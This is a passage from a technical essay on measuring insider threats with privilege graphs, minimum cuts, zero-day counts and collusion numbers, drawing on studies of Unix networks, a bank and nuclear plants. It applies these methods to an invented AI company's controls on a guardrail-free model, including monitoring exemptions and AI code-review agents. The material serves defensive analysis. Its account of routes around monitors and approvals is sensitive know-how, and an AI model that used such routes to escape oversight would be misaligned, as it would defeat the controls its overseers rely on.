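To calculate the average effort, they convert the graph into a Markov chain, a model in which the next move depends only on the current state. Here a state is the set of privileges that the attacker has gained so far. The mean effort before something succeeds is one divided by the sum of the rates of all the available arrows. The probability that a particular arrow succeeds first is its share of that sum. The mean effort from state *k* to the target is then:

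METF(*k*) = 1/Σλ + Σ (λ*ᵢ*/Σλ) × METF(*i*)

Here λ*ᵢ* is the rate of the arrow that leads to state *i*, and METF stands for "mean effort to security failure". The program works backwards from the target, where the remaining effort is zero.

Ortalo, Deswarte and Kaâniche applied this to different kinds of attacker in *Experimenting Quantitative Evaluation Tools for Monitoring Operational Security*. Suppose an insider has one path with two steps, each with a rate of 1. A careless setting then opens another path, whose first step has a rate of 1 and whose second has a rate of 0.1.

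| Attacker | Behaviour | Mean effort before | Mean effort after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | Knows the whole graph and takes the easiest path | 2 | 2 |
| Total memory | Tries every available arrow, including any passed over earlier | 2 | 1.85 |
| Memoryless | Considers only the arrows from the point just reached | 2 | 6 |

The memoryless attacker spends 0.5 units on the first step, because two arrows with a rate of 1 are available. Half the time the remaining step takes 1 unit and half the time it takes 10, so the average total is 0.5 + 0.5 + 5 = 6. Adding a weakness has apparently tripled the system's security, because the attacker never turns back from the hard path.

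Ortalo and colleagues considered the shortest-path assumption unsatisfactory because an attacker would need every privilege in it to map the whole graph. That objection is reasonable for outside attackers but much weaker for insiders, some of whom may have written the access rules.

Dacier and colleagues worked through an example of a department with students, professors and system staff, and calculated the mean time each role would need to gain certain protected accounts. PhD students could obtain one of the accounts in 0.19 weeks, while professors needed 0.36. One PhD student could easily gain the privileges of a system staff member, which made the whole group more dangerous than its formal position suggested. For an ordinary user, the direct attack on the same account took a week on average, but the calculated mean was 0.31 weeks because there was also an indirect path through five other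 sets of privileges.

### Monitoring a real network

The LAAS team then tried the measures on a working Unix network. In *Experimenting with quantitative evaluation tools for monitoring operational security*, Ortalo, Deswarte and Kaaniche (1999) report that they monitored it for nearly two years. Their detailed record of events covers the first 13 months, from June 1995 to July 1996.

The network had about 700 users, more than a hundred workstations and one shared file system. The tools looked for 13 kinds of weakness, including guessable passwords and start-up files that other people could edit, and produced 385 daily graphs. For each day, Ortalo and colleagues measured how hard it would be for someone with the minimal privileges of any registered user to reach either the super-user account or the administrators' group. Security was not a main concern on this network. The team did not ask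 anyone to fix the weaknesses, because they wanted to see how the measurements changed during normal use.

These three events show how differently the measures could respond:

| Date and target | What happened | Change in number of paths | Memoryless effort | Total-memory effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 August 1995, administrators' group | One user's settings gave nearly 600 others a means of attack | +3,445 | +108% | Too complex to compute |
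| 18 October 1995, super-user | A user let everyone edit a file that controls trusted logins | +2 | −8% | −27% |
| 21 March 1996, super-user | Direct attacks became possible for everyone, among other changes | 0 | −98% | −98% |

In March 1996 the effort needed to become super-user fell by 98%, but the number of paths was the same as the day before. On other days the number of paths changed without any real effect on security, so an administrator who relied on this number would have had many false alarms and missed some serious events. The length of the shortest path changed too rarely, only three times in 13 months across both targets.

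The total-memory figure gave the most sensible results. When the team could compute it, it fell every time a single new weakness appeared. But the calculation became too complex when there were many paths. For the administrators' group, the figure was unavailable for most of the period, including in August 1995, when an administrator would have wanted it. The memoryless figure was easier to compute and reflected the important events, though it sometimes moved in the wrong direction. Ortalo and colleagues concluded that administrators using it should investigate any large change, up or down.

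They also compared these measures with the plain list of weaknesses that ordinary checking tools produced. Security did not always fall when the number of severe weaknesses rose, because a severe weakness on an account that gives no access to other accounts matters less than a mild one on a path to the super-user.

The experiment tested whether the figures moved sensibly when the system changed, but real attacks were too rare to test whether the figures predicted them. The rates were also rough. Ortalo and colleagues sorted attacks into four levels, each ten times harder than the last, and admitted that the assignments were rather arbitrary. In their later slides, *Towards Quantitative Security Evaluation*, Deswarte and Kaâniche asked how a real attacker would behave and whether the model was valid in the real world. Deswarte (2006) raised the same doubts in *From Dependability to Security*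 and added, "We need real data". The plan was to observe intruders with honeypots, decoy computers set up to attract attacks, although Deswarte and Kaâniche did not expect plausible attack rates from them. Honeypots would also provide little data on employees with legitimate access.

Counting every control as one avoids invented rates. This is an even cruder assumption about difficulty, but readers can see and dispute it more easily.

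### Trust between colleagues at a bank

Insiders can use colleagues' trust as well as permissions. In *Quantitative Evaluation of Information System Security Experimented in a Bank Organization*, Ortalo and Deswarte drew arrows for trust between people at a small rural bank branch in France. An arrow meant that one employee trusted another enough for the trusted person to obtain the first one's privileges. Their model had 35 employees, six of whom could approve certain loans above $100,000. Of the other 29, 26 had at least one path to that authority.

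The number of paths was again a poor guide to mean effort. One service agent had 671 paths and a mean effort of 0.285, while a clerk with only 65 paths had a mean effort of 0.277. Ortalo and Deswarte thought the figures could reveal someone whose informal power was out of line with their position, but they found no such case. They did not suggest that the bank regulate its employees' friendships.

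Ortalo and Deswarte also examined whether requiring a second person's approval would stop an employee from stealing from a customer through bearer bonds, which are hard to trace. Bank executives judged that abusing a customer's trust was twice as hard as abusing a colleague's, which gave rates of 0.5 and 1. The mean effort was therefore 2 without a second approval, and 2 + 1/*n* if any of *n* colleagues could give one. It rose to 3 if only one colleague could approve, but only to 2.17 if any of six could. They recommended giving the task of approval to one or two employees.

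A required approval counts as one control whether one person or sixty can give it, so an AI company should record the number of possible approvers beside the count. The formula treats each additional colleague as another chance of success, but a colleague who refuses may also report the request, so the insider's risk grows with each person asked. A very small group of approvers is also a problem, because the insider may be one of them.

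### Predicting how permissions will spread

A privilege graph describes the permissions on one day, but people keep creating accounts, joining groups and granting access. A broader question is whether any sequence of allowed changes could ever give someone a particular right. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman proved in 1976 that this question is undecidable in general, meaning no program can answer it correctly for every possible set of rules.

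The model represents a system's state as a table of rights, with a row for each user and a column for each object. Rules of the form "if these rights are present, make these changes" can add or remove rights, users and objects. Because the table can grow without limit, the rules can imitate any computer program, and they can be written so that a given right leaks if and only if the program finishes. No general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will finish, so none can determine whether the right will leak.

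This does not prevent a company from searching today's graph, which has a fixed number of points. But a company that wants a guarantee about every future state has to limit its rules to ones it can analyse. The take-grant model, which Frank and Bishop (1996), in *Extending The Take-Grant Protection System*, summarise and extend, has only four rules for changing rights:

- Take: a user with the "take" right over Y can acquire any right that Y holds.
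- Grant: a user with the "grant" right over Y can give Y any right that the user holds.
- Create: a user can create something new and hold rights over it.
- Remove: a user can delete a right they hold.

Under these rules, a program can determine in linear time whether a right could reach a particular user, so doubling the number of objects and rights roughly doubles the running time. The trade-off, as Dacier and Deswarte point out, is that the model cannot restrict which rights a person passes on. For example, it cannot express a rule that lets a team leader grant access to the evaluation system but not to the training system.

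Frank and Bishop calculate how far rights could spread by applying the take-grant rules until nothing changes. They can ignore the removal of rights because none of these rules depends on somebody lacking a right. Separation of duties does depend on people lacking certain rights, so a calculation that only adds rights will include false routes in which people approve their own requests. These routes make the company look less safe than it is, and if there are many, analysts may stop checking the list of routes.

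Take-grant analysts use separate rules for information that moves without any change in rights. If one person can write to a file and another can read it, information can pass between them. Similarly, an employee with no access to a guardrail-free model might use one through a colleague's program that forwards prompts and returns the answers. A graph made only from permissions would not show this route, so the analyst has to add an arrow for it.

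Frank and Bishop also assign costs to steps, but they warn that the lowest-cost route is not always the most likely. In their example, people pirating software would not pass messages through the Software Publishers' Association's computers, even if that were the shortest route. An insider may likewise accept an extra approval step to avoid a closely watched system.

### When knowledge makes a step easier

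So far, each arrow has been equally difficult for everyone who reaches its starting point. But insiders are defined partly by what they know, and the right knowledge can make a hard step easy. *Towards A Theory Of Insider Threat Assessment* (Chinchani, Iyer and colleagues, 2005) accounts for this with a "key challenge graph". Its points are computers or people, and reaching a point gives the insider a "key", which may be a password, a document or any other useful information. Each arrow is hard to follow without the right key and easy with it.

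In the main example, a bank teller wants to reach the business accounts, which only the manager handles. The direct route is well protected, but the teller knows the manager rarely installs security updates. The teller breaks into the manager's computer, exchanges the manager's credentials for a temporary key at another server, and uses that key to open the accounts. Only the manager's computer has a technical flaw. The teller's moves do not form a single path through the graph, because some are detours to collect a key.

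An analyst counting controls can put two counts on an arrow in the same way. A request to use the guardrail-free model might normally face three controls, but only one if the requester already has a ticket for an approved evaluation. The ticket then needs protection too, even though it gives no access by itself.

Keys make the calculation much harder. Chinchani and colleagues proved that finding the attack that takes the least effort is NP-hard, and that even approximating that effort closely is difficult. They compared an exhaustive search with a faster approximate method on 1,000 random graphs of 15 points each. The fast method did well when an attack had three or four steps but worse when it had ten or more. Its errors overestimated the effort an attack would take, so a company that relied on it could think itself safer than it was. The tests also did not measure how well analysts can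 identify the keys in a real organisation, which Chinchani and colleagues expected to do partly by hand.

### Steps that need two permissions at once

The invented company's graph still lacks the contractor's original route, which requires both the model owner's approval and the monitoring exemption. An ordinary arrow starts from a single point, so it cannot show that the contractor needs both.

Dacier and Deswarte's rules contain joint conditions. For example, one arrow exists only if one user owns a file and another user runs it. Dacier and Deswarte check these conditions against current permissions before drawing the arrow, so the finished graph does not need to show them. This works if all but one of the requirements are already met, but not if the insider has to acquire two things during the attack.

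One solution is to have each point record everything the insider has acquired. The contractor could have neither item, the approval alone, the exemption alone, or both, which makes four points. With twenty such items, the graph could need 2²⁰ points, or more than a million. The number of states in the LAAS team's total-memory calculation grew in the same way, because each state was a set of privileges.

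A neater repair is to borrow the AND node from attack trees. Arrows lead from "approval" and "exemption" to the AND node, and another from there to unrestricted model use. The search program counts each AND node's unmet requirements, subtracts one when it reaches a requirement, and continues past the node when the count reaches zero. This takes little more time than an ordinary search. Finding the fewest controls is harder because the two requirements may depend on the same earlier step, and adding their counts would count that step twice, as it did in the attack tree.

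The way the analyst draws the joint requirement can change what the company thinks it has achieved. Suppose it stops contractors from editing the engineers' set-up script:

| How the graph treats the two approvals | Contractor's count before the fix | Contractor's count after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves them out | 1 | No route |
| Gives each its own arrow to the goal | 1 | 1 |
| Joins them with an AND node | 1 | 2 |

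Only the AND node gives the right answer. With separate arrows, the company would think closing the script had achieved nothing, and with no arrows for the approvals, it would think contractors could no longer reach the goal.

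## Shortest routes and minimum cuts: two counts that are often confused

The counts so far give the fewest controls that an insider in a given role has to defeat. A security team also needs to know the fewest controls it would have to make reliable in order to stop every route. In a graph with one control on each arrow, this number is the minimum cut. People confuse the two counts because both are small numbers from the same diagram, but one can rise while the other falls.

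Suppose the invented company could arrange its controls in any of these ways, with no control on more than one route:

| Arrangement | Fewest controls on any route | Minimum cut |
|---|---|---|
| One route with five controls in a row | 5 | 1 |
| Four separate routes with two controls each | 2 | 4 |
| The same four routes, plus a fifth with one control | 1 | 5 |

An insider on the single route must defeat all five controls, and the company can stop them by making any one reliable. With four separate routes, the insider must defeat only two controls, while the company must keep at least one control working on every route. The fifth route makes the company worse off on both counts. But it also raises the minimum cut from four to five, so a manager who mistook the minimum cut for the number of controls an insider must defeat would think security had improved.

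### The two meanings of "cut"

Some of the confusion comes from the word "cut". In fault-tree analysis, a minimal cut set is a minimal attack set, so it describes one way for the attacker to succeed. In graph theory, a cut is a set of arrows whose removal separates the start from the goal, so here it describes what the defender could remove to block every route.

A graph cut is useful to whoever wants to stop the traffic, and that can be the attacker. *Maximum Flows & Minimum Cuts*, a chapter of course material from the University of Illinois, describes an early study by Harris and Ross, who were looking for a cut to plan an attack. They worked out how much material the railways could carry from Russia into Europe, and the cheapest way to disrupt the network by destroying track, which they called "the bottleneck".

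In the invented company's attack tree, the minimal attack sets were {*a*}, the configuration change, and {*b*, *c*}, the model owner's approval together with the monitoring exemption. Fault-tree software would report that the smallest minimal cut set has one member. Someone who mistook this for a graph cut would conclude that the company only had to strengthen the configuration review, but an insider could still use *b* and *c*. The smallest blocking sets have two controls each, {*a*, *b*} and {*a*, *c*}.

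### Why the minimum cut equals the number of separate routes

If every arrow in a graph has one control and no control appears on two arrows, the minimum cut equals the largest number of routes that share no arrow. This follows from a theorem that *Menger's Paths with Minimum Mergings* (2008) credits to Menger (1927).

If four routes share no arrows, the defender has to remove at least one arrow from each, so the minimum cut is at least four. It is harder to see that the defender never needs to remove more arrows than the largest number of routes that share no arrows.

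To find the separate routes, a program picks any route and marks its arrows as used. It then searches again, moving forwards along unused arrows or backwards along used ones. A backward move frees a used arrow and changes the earlier route that used it. Suppose a researcher can gain either an evaluation account or a training account, each of which leads to the goal, and the evaluation account also leads to the training account. If the program first picks the route through both accounts, no second route avoids the used arrows. The program can then move backwards along the arrow between the accounts, which replaces the first route with two, one through each account.

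Eventually the program can no longer reach the goal. The start and the points it can still reach form a group. Every arrow that leaves this group is in use, or the program would have followed it. No used arrow leads back in, or the program would have followed it backwards. Each route therefore leaves the group exactly once, so the number of arrows leaving the group equals the number of routes. Removing those arrows separates the start from the goal.

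Ford and Fulkerson (1954), in *Notes on Linear Programming*, proved a more general result, now known as the max-flow min-cut theorem. If each arrow has a capacity, the largest flow from start to goal equals the smallest total capacity of any cut. If the analyst sets each arrow's capacity to the cost of making its control reliable, the calculation finds the cheapest set of controls to strengthen. The analyst assigns an infinite cost to any arrow the company cannot block, such as a permission engineers need every day, to keep it out of the result.

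The theorem also makes the answer easy to check. An analyst who says four controls are enough can delete those four arrows and show that no route remains. To prove that three would not be enough, the analyst can list four routes with no arrow in common. A board member could follow both arguments without understanding the software.

### What counts as a layer of defence

Companies often describe their security in layers, but a layer can mean little more than a type of control. A stricter definition is a set of controls that would stop every route even if all other controls failed. A layer in this sense is a blocking set, and two layers are separate if they share no controls.

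If each arrow has one control, the largest number of separate layers equals the number of controls on the shortest route. Schrijver (2003), in *A Course in Combinatorial Optimization*, credits this observation to Robacker (1956) and proves it by grouping the points by their distance from the start.

Suppose a contractor could gain an engineer's account or an evaluator's account by defeating one control. Those accounts are at distance one. The engineer's account leads to the model registry and the training scheduler, and the evaluator's leads to the registry, so both systems are at distance two. Each system leads to unrestricted model use, at distance three. The layers are then:

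- The two controls between the contractor and the accounts.
- The three controls between the accounts and the systems.
- The two controls between the systems and unrestricted model use.

Every route must pass from distance zero to one, from one to two, and from two to three, so the controls in any one layer together stop every route. No arrow can jump from distance zero to two, because the point at its end would then be at distance one. Each control is therefore in at most one layer. The control on an extra arrow from the evaluator's account to the engineer's would be in no layer, because both accounts are at distance one.

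A fourth separate layer is impossible, because every layer must include at least one control on the shortest route, and that route has only three. In general, if the shortest route has *d* controls, the maximum number of separate layers is *d*.

The result also holds when an arrow has several controls or none. Schrijver shows that an arrow with two controls can contribute to two layers, and an arrow with no controls contributes to none. A company that monitors its guardrail-free model but not its retraining jobs therefore doesn't have a complete layer of monitoring, however good the monitor is.

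Together, the two results also limit how many separate layers a company can build with a given number of controls. If the minimum cut is four, every layer needs at least four controls, so three separate layers need at least twelve. A company with ten controls and four separate routes therefore cannot have three complete layers, wherever it puts the controls.

### How shared controls break both results

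Now suppose the company grants access when any two of three managers approve, and let *a*, *b* and *c* stand for their approvals. The three routes have controls *a* and *b*, *b* and *c*, and *a* and *c*. Every route has two controls, so the result about layers would suggest that the company has two separate layers.

No two of the company's blocking sets are separate. No single control is on all three routes, so each blocking set needs at least two controls, and two separate sets would need four when the company has only three. The result about separate routes also fails, because the smallest blocking set has two controls, but any two routes share a control, so the largest number of routes with nothing in common is one.

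Drawing these routes separately would hide the problem. The graph would have six arrows, two on each route, with a shortest route of two and a minimum cut of three. With the arrows ordered *a* then *b*, *b* then *c*, and *c* then *a*, it would appear to have two separate layers of three arrows, but both layers would consist of the same three approvals. The minimum cut would also be too high, because holding two approvals is enough to stop every route.

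The count of two is still useful because it means that the failure of one control cannot open a route. But the company lacks the protection people usually expect from two layers, which is that each can stop an insider even if the other fails completely. If the company divides the three approvals between two departments, one department must hold at least two of them, which are enough to open a route if that department fails.

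The gap can be larger. If the company grants access when any three of five managers approve, every route has three controls. A blocking set also needs three managers, because if only two were reliable, the other three could still approve. Two separate layers would need six managers, so the five managers form only one layer.

The controls in these examples are shared by design, and the diagram can show this if the analyst labels them correctly. Controls with different names can also fail together, for instance because one administrator runs both, and no label would show that.

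### Why counting distinct controls is hard

Shared controls can also make shortest-route programs give the wrong answer. These programs rely on the rule that the best route through a point begins with the best way of reaching that point. Suppose an insider can reach an evaluation server by defeating either control *x* or both *y* and *z*, and getting from the server to the goal also requires defeating *y* and *z*. A program that adds up the controls at each step keeps the one-control way of reaching the server and reports a total of three. If controls stay defeated, the correct answer is two, because an insider who reaches the server by defeating *y* and *z* has no more controls to defeat.

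The general problem is NP-hard, as it was for attack trees with shared steps, but here the difficulty arises even in a simple chain with no AND nodes. Suppose an insider must pass thirty checkpoints in a row and can pass each one by defeating any of several controls. The insider wants the smallest set of controls that includes an option for every checkpoint. This is the hitting set problem, a standard hard problem. The defender's problem has the same form, since the defender wants the smallest set of controls that includes at least one from every route.

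Wang, Jajodia and colleagues studied a version of the insider's problem in *k-Zero Day Safety* (2010). A zero-day vulnerability is a software flaw that the defender does not know about and so cannot fix. Since nobody can measure how likely an unknown flaw is, they proposed counting how many an attacker would need:

*k*(asset) = the minimum, over all attacks that reach the asset, of the number of distinct zero-day vulnerabilities used

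A network is *k*-zero-day safe if every successful attack needs at least *k* distinct zero-day vulnerabilities. A flaw exploited on two computers counts once, because the same technique works on both. Replacing "zero-day vulnerabilities" with "controls" gives the number an AI company needs to calculate for each role. Like a simple count of controls, the metric ignores that some are harder to defeat than others.

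Wang and colleagues showed that finding the exact value of *k* is NP-hard. Their method works backwards from the asset and can take exponential time. But they pointed out that a defender may only need to know whether *k* reaches some small target, and checking this takes polynomial time if the target is fixed.

A company with 40 controls could use this to test whether every role faces at least four. The analyst takes each set of up to three controls, assumes the insider has defeated them, and searches the graph for an open route. If no search finds one, the role's count is at least four. There are 9,880 sets of three, 780 pairs, 40 single controls and one case with no controls defeated, so each role needs 10,701 searches. A computer can do this easily, and the method also works with AND nodes.

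*An Efficient Approach to Assessing the Risk of Zero-Day Vulnerabilities* (Albanese, Jajodia and colleagues, 2013) proposes faster methods for larger problems, which estimate *k* without first building the whole attack graph. An estimate based on the best route found so far can be too high, because a better route may exist, but it cannot be too low. A company that uses such an estimate should therefore treat it as an upper limit on its protection.

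### Turning an attack tree into a list of places to protect

In the 1970s, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission needed to decide which parts of a power plant to protect against sabotage. One of its guidelines treated essentially all safety-related equipment as vital. Plants have many backup systems, so protecting all of this equipment heavily would have been expensive and disruptive. Varnado and Ortiz, in *Fault Tree Analysis for Vital Area Identification* (1979), described a way to find the smallest set of areas that it would be enough to protect.

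The analyst builds a fault tree for a release of radioactive material, then replaces each act of sabotage with the places where someone could carry it out. The tree's minimal cut sets are now combinations of areas that a saboteur would have to enter. The analyst then negates the tree to find the combinations of areas that would stop every scenario if guards kept the saboteur out of them.

Varnado and Whitehead (2008), in *Vital Area Identification for U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Nuclear Power Reactor Licensees*, explain how to do this by hand. The analyst changes every AND to an OR and every OR to an AND, and changes each event from "the saboteur enters this area" to "the saboteur cannot enter this area". This works because a defender has to block every alternative under an OR node but only one requirement under an AND node.

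The invented company's tree was (*a* OR *b*) AND (*a* OR *c*). After the swap, it becomes (*a* AND *b*) OR (*a* AND *c*), and each letter now means that the control holds. To block the attack, the configuration review must hold, along with either the owner's approval or the monitoring exemption. These are the two blocking sets given earlier.

Varnado and Ortiz reported results for several plants. Each had 20 to 40 vital areas, including three to seven from which a saboteur could cause a release without entering any other. There were also about 50 to 90 combinations of two or more areas that would allow a release. These represented millions of combinations of individual acts, because a saboteur could carry out many different acts in the same room. *Vital Area Analysis for Nuclear Power Plants* (Varnado and Haarman, 1980) reports that analysts had studied about 30 plants by 1980.

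The method usually produces several sets. Sandia Corporation's *An Introduction to Vital Area Identification* (2005) emphasises that a plant can choose any one set but must then protect every area in it. Varnado and Whitehead suggest choosing by cost, the reliability of the equipment inside, and the effect on safety. Locked doors can delay operators in an emergency. Lifting the access controls during emergencies would avoid the delay, but a saboteur could then start an emergency to get into the rest of the plant. An AI company that waives approvals during outages has the same weakness.

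A minimal set of protected areas provides only one layer of protection. For each area in the set, there is at least one sabotage scenario in which it is the only protected area the saboteur has to enter, so if its protection fails, nothing else in the set stops that scenario. The plants that Varnado and Ortiz studied could not have had two separate layers of protected areas, because any area that is enough on its own for sabotage has to be in every set. A second layer would have needed another barrier around the same rooms. At the invented company, *a* is likewise in both blocking sets, so to get a second layer the company would have to add a second control to configuration changes.

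### Cutting a graph with no single goal

The minimum cut needs a start and a goal, but some defenders want to limit how far an attacker could spread from any starting point. *Heat-ray* (Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, 2009) studied "identity snowball" attacks, in which someone who has taken over one computer uses the accounts logged in there to take over others, then repeats the process. Its graph covered 8.5 days in March 2007 at one large organisation, and had 351,919 points (computers, accounts and security groups) and 4,516,176 arrows.

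An ordinary minimum cut between two of these computers might only isolate one of them. Dunagan and colleagues instead looked for a sparse cut, a small set of arrows whose removal splits the graph into two large parts. Finding the best one is NP-hard, so they estimated which arrows mattered most. Their program picked a sample of starting points, traced the shortest paths to and from each, and counted how many of these paths crossed each arrow.

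Some of the removals the program proposed would have stopped people from doing their jobs, so it presented 900 proposals at a time and adjusted the next batch based on which ones the user accepted. Over ten rounds, the user accepted 1,745 of the 9,000 proposals. The process took less than three hours.

To measure the effect, Dunagan and colleagues sampled 1,000 computers and counted those from which an attack could reach more than 1,000 others. The number fell from 981 to 453 after one round and to 41 after ten, a reduction of 96%. The changes accepted in the first round were removing administrative rights from nine groups and securing 69 automated scripts.

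Simpler rules did much worse. Removing administrative rights from groups that had many members and access to many computers left more than 503 dangerous starting points. Restricting where powerful accounts could log in left more than 776, and combining the two rules left more than 240. These rules ranked each group or account by its own connections rather than its position in the wider graph.

The 96% comes from a single organisation and describes the graph after the accepted arrows were removed. Dunagan and colleagues judged the proposals themselves, using guidelines they had developed after working with administrators. The measure also doesn't show how many steps an attack would take, and a computer that no longer counted as dangerous might still have been able to reach 900 others. An AI company concerned with one goal can use the ordinary minimum cut, which is easier to calculate, but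 it would have to deal with unacceptable removals in the same way.

### Removing arrows when a full cut is not possible

Most recent work on removing arrows concerns Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions. Guo, Ward and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable Edge Blocking Algorithms for Defending Active Directory Style Attack Graphs*, describe Heat-ray as the paper that motivated BloodHound. They consider a defender who can block only a limited number of arrows and wants to give the attacker's best remaining route the lowest possible chance of success. If checking and removing one permission takes an hour, for example, a team can remove eight in an eight-hour day.

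In their model, each arrow has a probability of failure, and the attacker chooses the route most likely to succeed. If a route has two arrows with failure rates of 10% and 50%, the attacker succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Taking the negative logarithm of each success rate turns the multiplication into addition, so an ordinary shortest-path program can find the attacker's best route.

The defender's choice is much harder. A program can find a minimum cut quickly when there is no limit on removals, but a limit makes the problem NP-hard, even when all the attack routes are short. Guo and colleagues developed methods that rely on these graphs often resembling an organisation chart, with departments as branches and a few exceptions connecting them. The methods handled synthetic graphs with tens of thousands of points. They might work less well at an AI company where many teams share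 the same training systems, because its graph would look less like a tree.

An administrator may also have good reasons to refuse a removal. Ngo (2026), in *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening*, notes that earlier optimisation methods often ignored this. One of Ngo's methods shows the administrator a dangerous path, lets them choose how to break it, and repeats this until ordinary accounts can no longer reach the most privileged ones. The aim is to use as few questions as possible. Ngo also points out that real graphs keep changing, partly because an arrow can appear when an administrator logs in to a computer. A cut that once blocked every route may therefore stop doing so.

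If people need every arrow on a route for their work, no acceptable cut exists, and the company has to add controls to that route instead. *A Matched Evaluation of QUBO Action Models and Defensive Remediation* (2026) uses a standard for success that allows both cutting routes and strengthening them. A set of fixes must stay within its budget and, for each protected pair of points, either remove every attack between them or ensure that any remaining attack costs at least a chosen amount. The paper tests this only on small scenarios that share one network layout, but the standard suits a board that requires at least three controls on every route. The company can leave alone any route that already has three, and either close or strengthen those with one or two.

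Menger's result that the maximum number of separate routes equals the minimum cut can fail when only routes up to a certain length count, according to *How quickly can you pack short paths?* (2024). If an analyst finds four separate routes that are too short, the company needs to change at least four arrows, but four changes may not be enough even if there is no fifth such route.

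## Counting people instead of controls

A route with two controls may need two accomplices or only one. If the same administrator approves access to a guardrail-free model and grants exemptions from monitoring, an insider who recruits that person gets past both. The collusion number reflects this because it is the fewest people, including the instigator, who can complete a route together.

### Replacing controls with people

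Varnado and Ortiz replaced acts of sabotage with the places where someone could carry them out. To find a collusion number, an analyst starts from the minimal attack sets and replaces controls with people in a similar way:

1. Add the instigator to each set, and replace every control with someone who can satisfy it or switch it off. If several people could do so, write a separate version of the set for each of them.
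2. Merge duplicates, so that a person who appears twice in a set counts once.
3. Delete any set that contains a smaller one.

The size of the smallest remaining set is the collusion number.

The invented company's minimal attack sets were {*a*}, a configuration change that gets past its reviewer, and {*b*, *c*}, the model owner's approval and an exemption from monitoring. Suppose one reviewer checks configuration changes and the head of monitoring grants exemptions. For an engineer, the corresponding sets of people are {engineer, reviewer} and {engineer, model owner, head of monitoring}. The smaller set has two people, so the collusion number is two.

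Now suppose the company names the model owner as deputy to the head of monitoring. The model owner can then do both jobs in the second set, which produces the smaller set {engineer, model owner}. The three-person set drops out because it contains this smaller one.

| Instigator | Fewest controls before the appointment | Collusion number before | Collusion number after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 1 | 2 | 2 |
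| Contractor who cannot submit configuration changes | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Model owner who can approve their own access | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The contractor still faces two controls after the appointment, so a count of controls would miss the change. The engineer's number also stays the same, but the engineer can now choose between two possible accomplices. The model owner no longer needs an accomplice.

Every set in the table includes the instigator because each row concerns one role. In a company-wide count, {model owner} would make {engineer, model owner} redundant, and the collusion number would be one.

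Merging duplicates can undercount the people needed if the analyst lists job titles instead of individuals. Suppose a change needs two different reviewers. If the analyst writes "reviewer" for both approvals, they merge into one person, and the calculation omits the protection the second reviewer was meant to provide. Writing "reviewer 1" and "reviewer 2" avoids this.

Nobody can bribe an automated monitor, so the analyst replaces it with the people who can switch it off or change its settings. The same applies to an AI agent that reviews code. If one engineer can edit the instructions of two such agents, the analyst replaces both approvals with that engineer and counts one person.

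Some controls can fail without an accomplice. For example, an inattentive reviewer might approve an engineer's harmful change without realizing what it does. This attack involves one person if the company counts only those who knowingly take part, but two if it counts everyone whose action the attack requires. The company should therefore state which count it is using.

### The Livermore study of a plutonium store

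Lawrence Livermore Laboratory did this kind of analysis for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission in the 1970s. In *A Digraph-Fault Tree Methodology for the Assessment of Material Control Systems* (1979), Lambert, Lim and Gilman assessed a simulated store for plutonium in solution. They based the store on part of a reprocessing plant in Barnwell, South Carolina, but changed the design substantially to test their method.

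The design had sensors on valves and floors, guards at the exits, and computers that compared activity with the day's authorised work. The computers could raise the alert through three levels above normal, and only the highest brought a full response from the guards. Every procedure in the area where staff handled plutonium required two people.

The study considered an insider who stole plutonium from one of the 131 places where somebody could reach it, during one stage of the plant's operation. Lambert and colleagues first drew a directed graph of how the plant and its safeguards would react to each of the thief's actions, with 157 loops through which the safeguards could respond. They then set aside the loops that could not affect this theft, such as those too slow to stop it, and converted the rest into a fault tree with 113 basic events and 126 AND and OR gates.

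The tree had 814,042 minimal attack sets, each with 21 to 28 events. Most of these events were not controls, because each set described the whole theft, including the stage of operation, the areas the thief crossed and the exit door. To see the monitors alone, the team had the program treat every other event as having already happened. This removed those events from the sets, and many of the shortened sets were identical or redundant. Only 286 remained, with two to eight events each. A theft that took more than twenty events to describe might therefore have to get past only two monitors.

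For the collusion analysis, Lambert and colleagues replaced events with the people who could bring them about. Their list had two storage operators, a maintenance worker, a computer operator, three control officers, three guards and a laboratory technician. The results depended on what the thieves were willing to risk and what they knew:

| How the theft succeeds | People needed |
|---|---|
| The safeguards raise no alarm | 3 |
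| The safeguards raise an alarm, but the response fails | 2 |
| The thieves know about existing equipment faults and use them to avoid an alarm | 2 |

The two storage operators took part in every successful theft. To steal without raising an alarm or relying on lucky faults, they also needed a third person, either the computer operator, the maintenance worker or the officer in charge of nuclear materials.

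Substitution did not always produce short sets. The analysis without known faults gave 24 sets with up to 13 members, because some events, such as an inadequate guard response, stayed in the sets alongside the people. The analysis with known faults gave 149 sets. In eight of them, the two operators needed only three particular pieces of equipment to be out of order.

Every result included both operators because Lambert and colleagues assumed that the two-person rule worked perfectly unless both partners were in the plot. Under this assumption, neither could deceive, distract or disable the other, so the analysis could not return a number below two. It found that one more person was enough to keep the alarms silent. If one operator could fool the other, the true numbers might be lower by one.

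A company that requires two signatures could make the same mistake. Its analyst would assume that getting the second signature always takes a real accomplice, calculate a collusion number of two, and report this as evidence that the signatures work. A better test is to recalculate the number assuming that the second signatory approves every request.

### What the Livermore probabilities mean

Lambert and colleagues also estimated how likely a theft was to succeed. For each minimal attack set, they multiplied the probabilities of its events, which they assumed to be independent. They gave the thief's own actions a probability of one, so the results apply only if the necessary people have already agreed to steal.

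| Conditions | Success without an alarm | Success despite an alarm | Success either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random faults only | 0.000039 | 0.000043 | 0.0000816 |
| Tampering, one plan | 0.083 | 0.084 | 0.15 |
| Tampering, multiple attempts | 0.303 | 0.354 | About 0.55 |

The first row means random faults would leave the store open to theft about 8 times in 100,000. This estimate favors the thieves, because it assumes they know about every fault as soon as it occurs and can use any of them.

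Tampering raised the estimate by a factor of more than 1,800. In this case, the thieves choose the plan with the best chance of success and interfere with the equipment that would block it, rather than waiting for a fault.

For multiple attempts, the calculation gives the chance that at least one of all the possible plans works. If two plans were independent and each had a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one would work is 1 − (0.9 × 0.9), or 19%. The same calculation over every set gives about 0.55. The study instead reports the chance of preventing theft, 0.46, which is easy to misread as the chance that theft succeeds.

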